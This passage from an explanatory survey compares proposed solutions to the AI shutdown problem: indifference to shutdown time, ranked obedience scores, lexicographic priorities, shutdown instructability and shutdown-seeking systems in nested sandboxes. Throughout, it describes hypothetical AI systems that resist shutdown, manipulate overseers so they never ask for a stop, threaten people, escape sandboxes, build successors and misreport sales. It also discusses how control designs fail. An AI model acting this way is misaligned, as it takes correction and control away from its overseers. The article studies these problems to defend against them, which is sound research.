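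Thornley replies that trammelling can create a preference where the system had none but cannot reverse an existing one. Resisting shutdown uses resources, so the system already prefers not to resist. This is a good reply where resistance uses resources for every shutdown time, but it does not cover cases where the system can interfere without using any. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* is also fairly optimistic that a solution exists, though it warns that changing the system's decision rule won't automatically provide one.

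### Ranking obedience above the task

A more direct approach is to make obedience matter more than anything the system could gain by disobeying. Nayebi does this with five separate scores, in order of priority: waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The system maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the lower scores can make up for failing to wait.

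Suppose the task score always lies between −10 and 10, and the weights are 100 for waiting, 50 for truth, 45 for low impact and 1 for the task. Waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, so a system that acts without permission loses 200 points. It could gain at most 100 from truth, 45 from low impact and 20 from the task, or 165 in total. The system therefore waits, however confident it is that the human will make a mistake.

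Nayebi proves that in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, a system with suitable weights always waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and otherwise does its task as well as it can. This result does not depend on what the system and the human each know or on how often the human errs, unlike Garber and colleagues' results for systems that share the human's payoff. A further theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to systems that create copies of themselves.

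The proof assumes that the system's scores measure the right things. Nayebi also shows that if the scores are learned and only approximately right, the chance of a failure in a single round is at most a constant times the size of the errors. But that size is the largest error in any possible situation, so a single bad value can spoil a score for truthfulness or low impact, as it spoiled the objective in Cross and colleagues' railway example. Nayebi accepts that the risk then depends on how well developers train and test the five scores. This is still progress if the scores are easier to get right than a complete account of what people value.

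Some of the definitions are also less protective than their names suggest. A system that sends no messages gets the maximum score for truthfulness, since it has said nothing false. The score for preserving the switch penalizes any change in the chance that the switch works. Taken literally, this would discourage the system from repairing a broken switch, which Soares and colleagues wanted the system to do.

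Nayebi's weights work because the task score has an upper limit. Without one, a large enough task score would outweigh any fixed weight. In the earlier example of a system with ten tasks ahead of it, the penalty for resisting had to rise from 1 to 63.3. This reflects the *Archimedean* property of ordinary numbers, which means that enough copies of a small quantity will add up to more than any larger one. A *non-Archimedean* utility lacks this property, so one kind of value can outrank any amount of another. The simplest kind is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary, where every word that begins with A comes before every word that begins with B, whatever letters follow.

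Benavoli and colleagues argue that obedience needs this kind of priority. They first show that adding a fixed value for shutdown to the value of the task fails. The owner wants the system off if she has said "shut down" and on if she has said "don't shut down", so no fixed value can be right in both cases. They therefore make the value of shutdown depend on her instruction, and rank compliance above the task. They concede that this would be hard for a system to learn from data about people's preferences.

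They also want systems to handle people's incomplete preferences, like those of the owner who had no settled way to compare profit and fairness. Thornley, by contrast, wants the system itself to have no preference about when it shuts down, even if its owner has a clear one.

Giving compliance absolute priority causes a problem when a system is uncertain whether it will comply, because any reduction in the chance of failing to comply then outweighs any amount of other work. A vending system that assigned a 99.9999% probability to its off switch working would check the switch again before selling another soda. Soares and colleagues warned that a system told to preserve its shutdown behavior above all else might use valuable resources checking it over and over. A designer could avoid this by having the system ignore very small risks, but would then have to choose a threshold.

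### An instruction that never comes

A system can obey every instruction to stop and still escape control if it influences whether people give one. Carey and Everitt consider a chatbot whose developers trained it to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might open a new window when the user tries to leave, which is plain disobedience. Or it might steer the conversation so that she never tries. To rule out both, they define three conditions:

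- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever the human asks.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks whenever, given what she can observe, stopping is better than letting the system carry on.
- *Caution*: stopping does no harm on average.

They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it obeys, is cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that such a system never leaves the human worse off on average than the neutral level of 0. Whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the system to stop, and it does. She therefore gets at least as much, on average, as she would by always stopping it. Caution guarantees that always stopping it would give her at least 0 on average.

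Each condition rules out a different problem. A vending system that sent its owner false sales reports might be obedient, stopping as soon as she asked, but it would not ensure vigilance, because she would have no reason to ask. A system that took over a hospital's power supply and removed the backup generators would fail the caution condition, because even a well-informed human could not shut it down without doing serious harm.

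Vigilance depends on the human as well as the system, so a designer can't guarantee it by working on the system alone. Nayebi shows that a system can meet all the requirements for corrigibility in a single round and still do more harm than good, because an inattentive human may approve harmful proposals. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi has to assume that she is vigilant and that stopping is harmless.

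The definition also allows some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure does more good than the manipulation does harm, a vigilant human has no reason to stop the system, so it can still count as shutdown instructable. They add that constant supervision may be impractical. An overseer can easily be vigilant by always asking for shutdown, but for the system to be useful, she must know when she doesn't have to ask.

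### Systems that want to shut down

The designs so far try to remove or outweigh a system's reason to stay on. A few researchers have proposed making shutdown the system's goal instead. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early model of an agent that shuts down as soon as it can, which is safe but not very useful. To get work out of such a system, people have to make shutdown hard to reach.

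In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving a system the primary goal of shutting down and a secondary goal of being helpful. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the off switch is just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Any ability that would worry them should give the system a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, if they don't want the system to have free access to the internet, they can set up a website that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they fear it could manipulate people, they can include puzzles about human psychology that open the inner sandbox when it solves them.

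If a system's goal is to be shut down, its best option while it is too weak to escape is to be helpful. If it becomes dangerous, it turns itself off. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes this goal as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. A system may try to avoid an ordinary tripwire, but one with this goal would try to trigger it.

However, the system might shut itself down in a harmful way, such as by blowing up the world, to use Conitzer's extreme example. It might also launch other systems first to make sure that nobody turns it back on. Soares and colleagues' objection to a large reward for shutdown applies here too, because a system that can't reach its switch might threaten people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it looks. If the designers got the inner sandbox right, a system that could threaten people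 effectively should indeed have an easier way to shut itself down. But the designers have to list the dangerous abilities in advance, and the system could use one they overlooked to manipulate people while it still couldn't reach the switch.

Conitzer also worries that if a useful system kept turning itself off, its owners would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, until a dangerous system could no longer get out and turn itself off. Another worry is that the system might work well for years, then find a way to shut down after people had come to depend on it.

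### What each design demands

| Design | What people must specify correctly | What performance is lost | Whether successors can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A safe shutdown | Losses from acting as if nobody will press the button | The system has no reason to ensure it |
| No preference about shutdown time | What counts as shutdown | Gains from running longer | Exact copies can; other successors may not |
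| Ranked scores | Five scores and their weights | Gains from acting without approval | Proved under assumptions about the scores |
| Shutdown as the main goal | A harmless shutdown and the signs of danger | All of it, once the system can reach the switch | The system may build others to keep itself off |

The main advantage of these designs over a better objective is that none of them requires a complete account of what people value. But even "shutdown" is hard to define. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the button. Stopping all the machines at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building down safely might require parts of the system to run for days. Thornley's design is the least demanding, because shutdown can mean that the system has received a particular signal, but this doesn't settle what should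 happen to the building.

Thorstad objects that these designs give up performance, a loss he calls a safety tax. He compares a neutral system to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will have more money if he doesn't, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion. The argument is flawed because paying makes jail less likely. A neutral system likewise doesn't account for the extra time that some actions give it to do useful work.

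Suppose a system can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. A neutral system chooses each option half the time, so it averages 3 instead of 4, yet it gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. If the second coin is worth 100, the average is 51 instead of 100. Thorstad points out that the absolute loss has no limit, but when there are only two possible times of shutdown, the loss can't exceed half the value of the better coin.

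The loss can be worse when the system's actions affect the odds of shutdown. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down afterwards. It has a 99% chance of avoiding shutdown if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals, so honest work earns $100 on average and theft earns $3. But theft earns $1 more whether or not the system is shut down, so a neutral system steals. Thornley answers that people can shut the system down and retrain it to count theft as bad, because it won't resist. That is reasonable if somebody notices the theft and the damage is small. But the neutral system still isn't safe to leave alone, since the threat of shutdown deters it less than it would an ordinary system.

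Thorstad thinks researchers may be accepting such losses to solve a problem that they haven't shown to be difficult. How much a principal should be willing to give up depends on the stakes. She might not accept losing half the benefits of a system that drafts speeches, but she might for one that runs an electricity grid, if she wouldn't dare to use an ordinary system there at all. The drawback of ranked scores is that they reward the system for waiting before every action, so it would be useless for cutting power to a line in time to prevent a fire.

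Successors are a problem for almost every design. If a neutral system's objective counts what happens after its own shutdown, a successor that continues its work serves that objective no matter when the shutdown comes, so neutrality gives the system no reason not to build one. Copies of a neutral system are also neutral, though, and building a different kind of successor would probably require a training process that people could notice. Nayebi's proof covers successors but not systems that an attacker has altered. Nayebi shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary altered system will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited period are possible.

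It is also unclear whether training will preserve any of these properties as systems become more capable. Clark reports an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that corrigibility could reinforce itself if training rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown, because small departures may then correct themselves. Clark notes that no result yet shows whether training leads to this or to systems that resist changes to their goals.

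A system that accepts correction from anyone would also obey someone who stole it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible system, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. It describes the problem of designing a system that accepts legitimate authority but refuses misuse as unsolved. Legitimate principals may also disagree with each other, since a system's developer, the deploying company and the users can all have a claim on what it does. Formal models of shutdown avoid this difficulty by assuming that whoever controls the shutdown button is entitled to press it.

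How much this matters depends on what the overseer can do. If an intruder can only stop the vending system, the owner loses some sales, although the same power over a hospital's electricity could kill people. An intruder who can rewrite the objective can send the stock to his own address. Soares and colleagues' original definition requires a system to accept attempts to alter it as well as attempts to turn it off. A principal can reduce the danger by letting many people stop the system but requiring several of them to agree before anyone changes its objective. This makes the system harder for one person to misuse, but it also slows the correction of a wrong objective.
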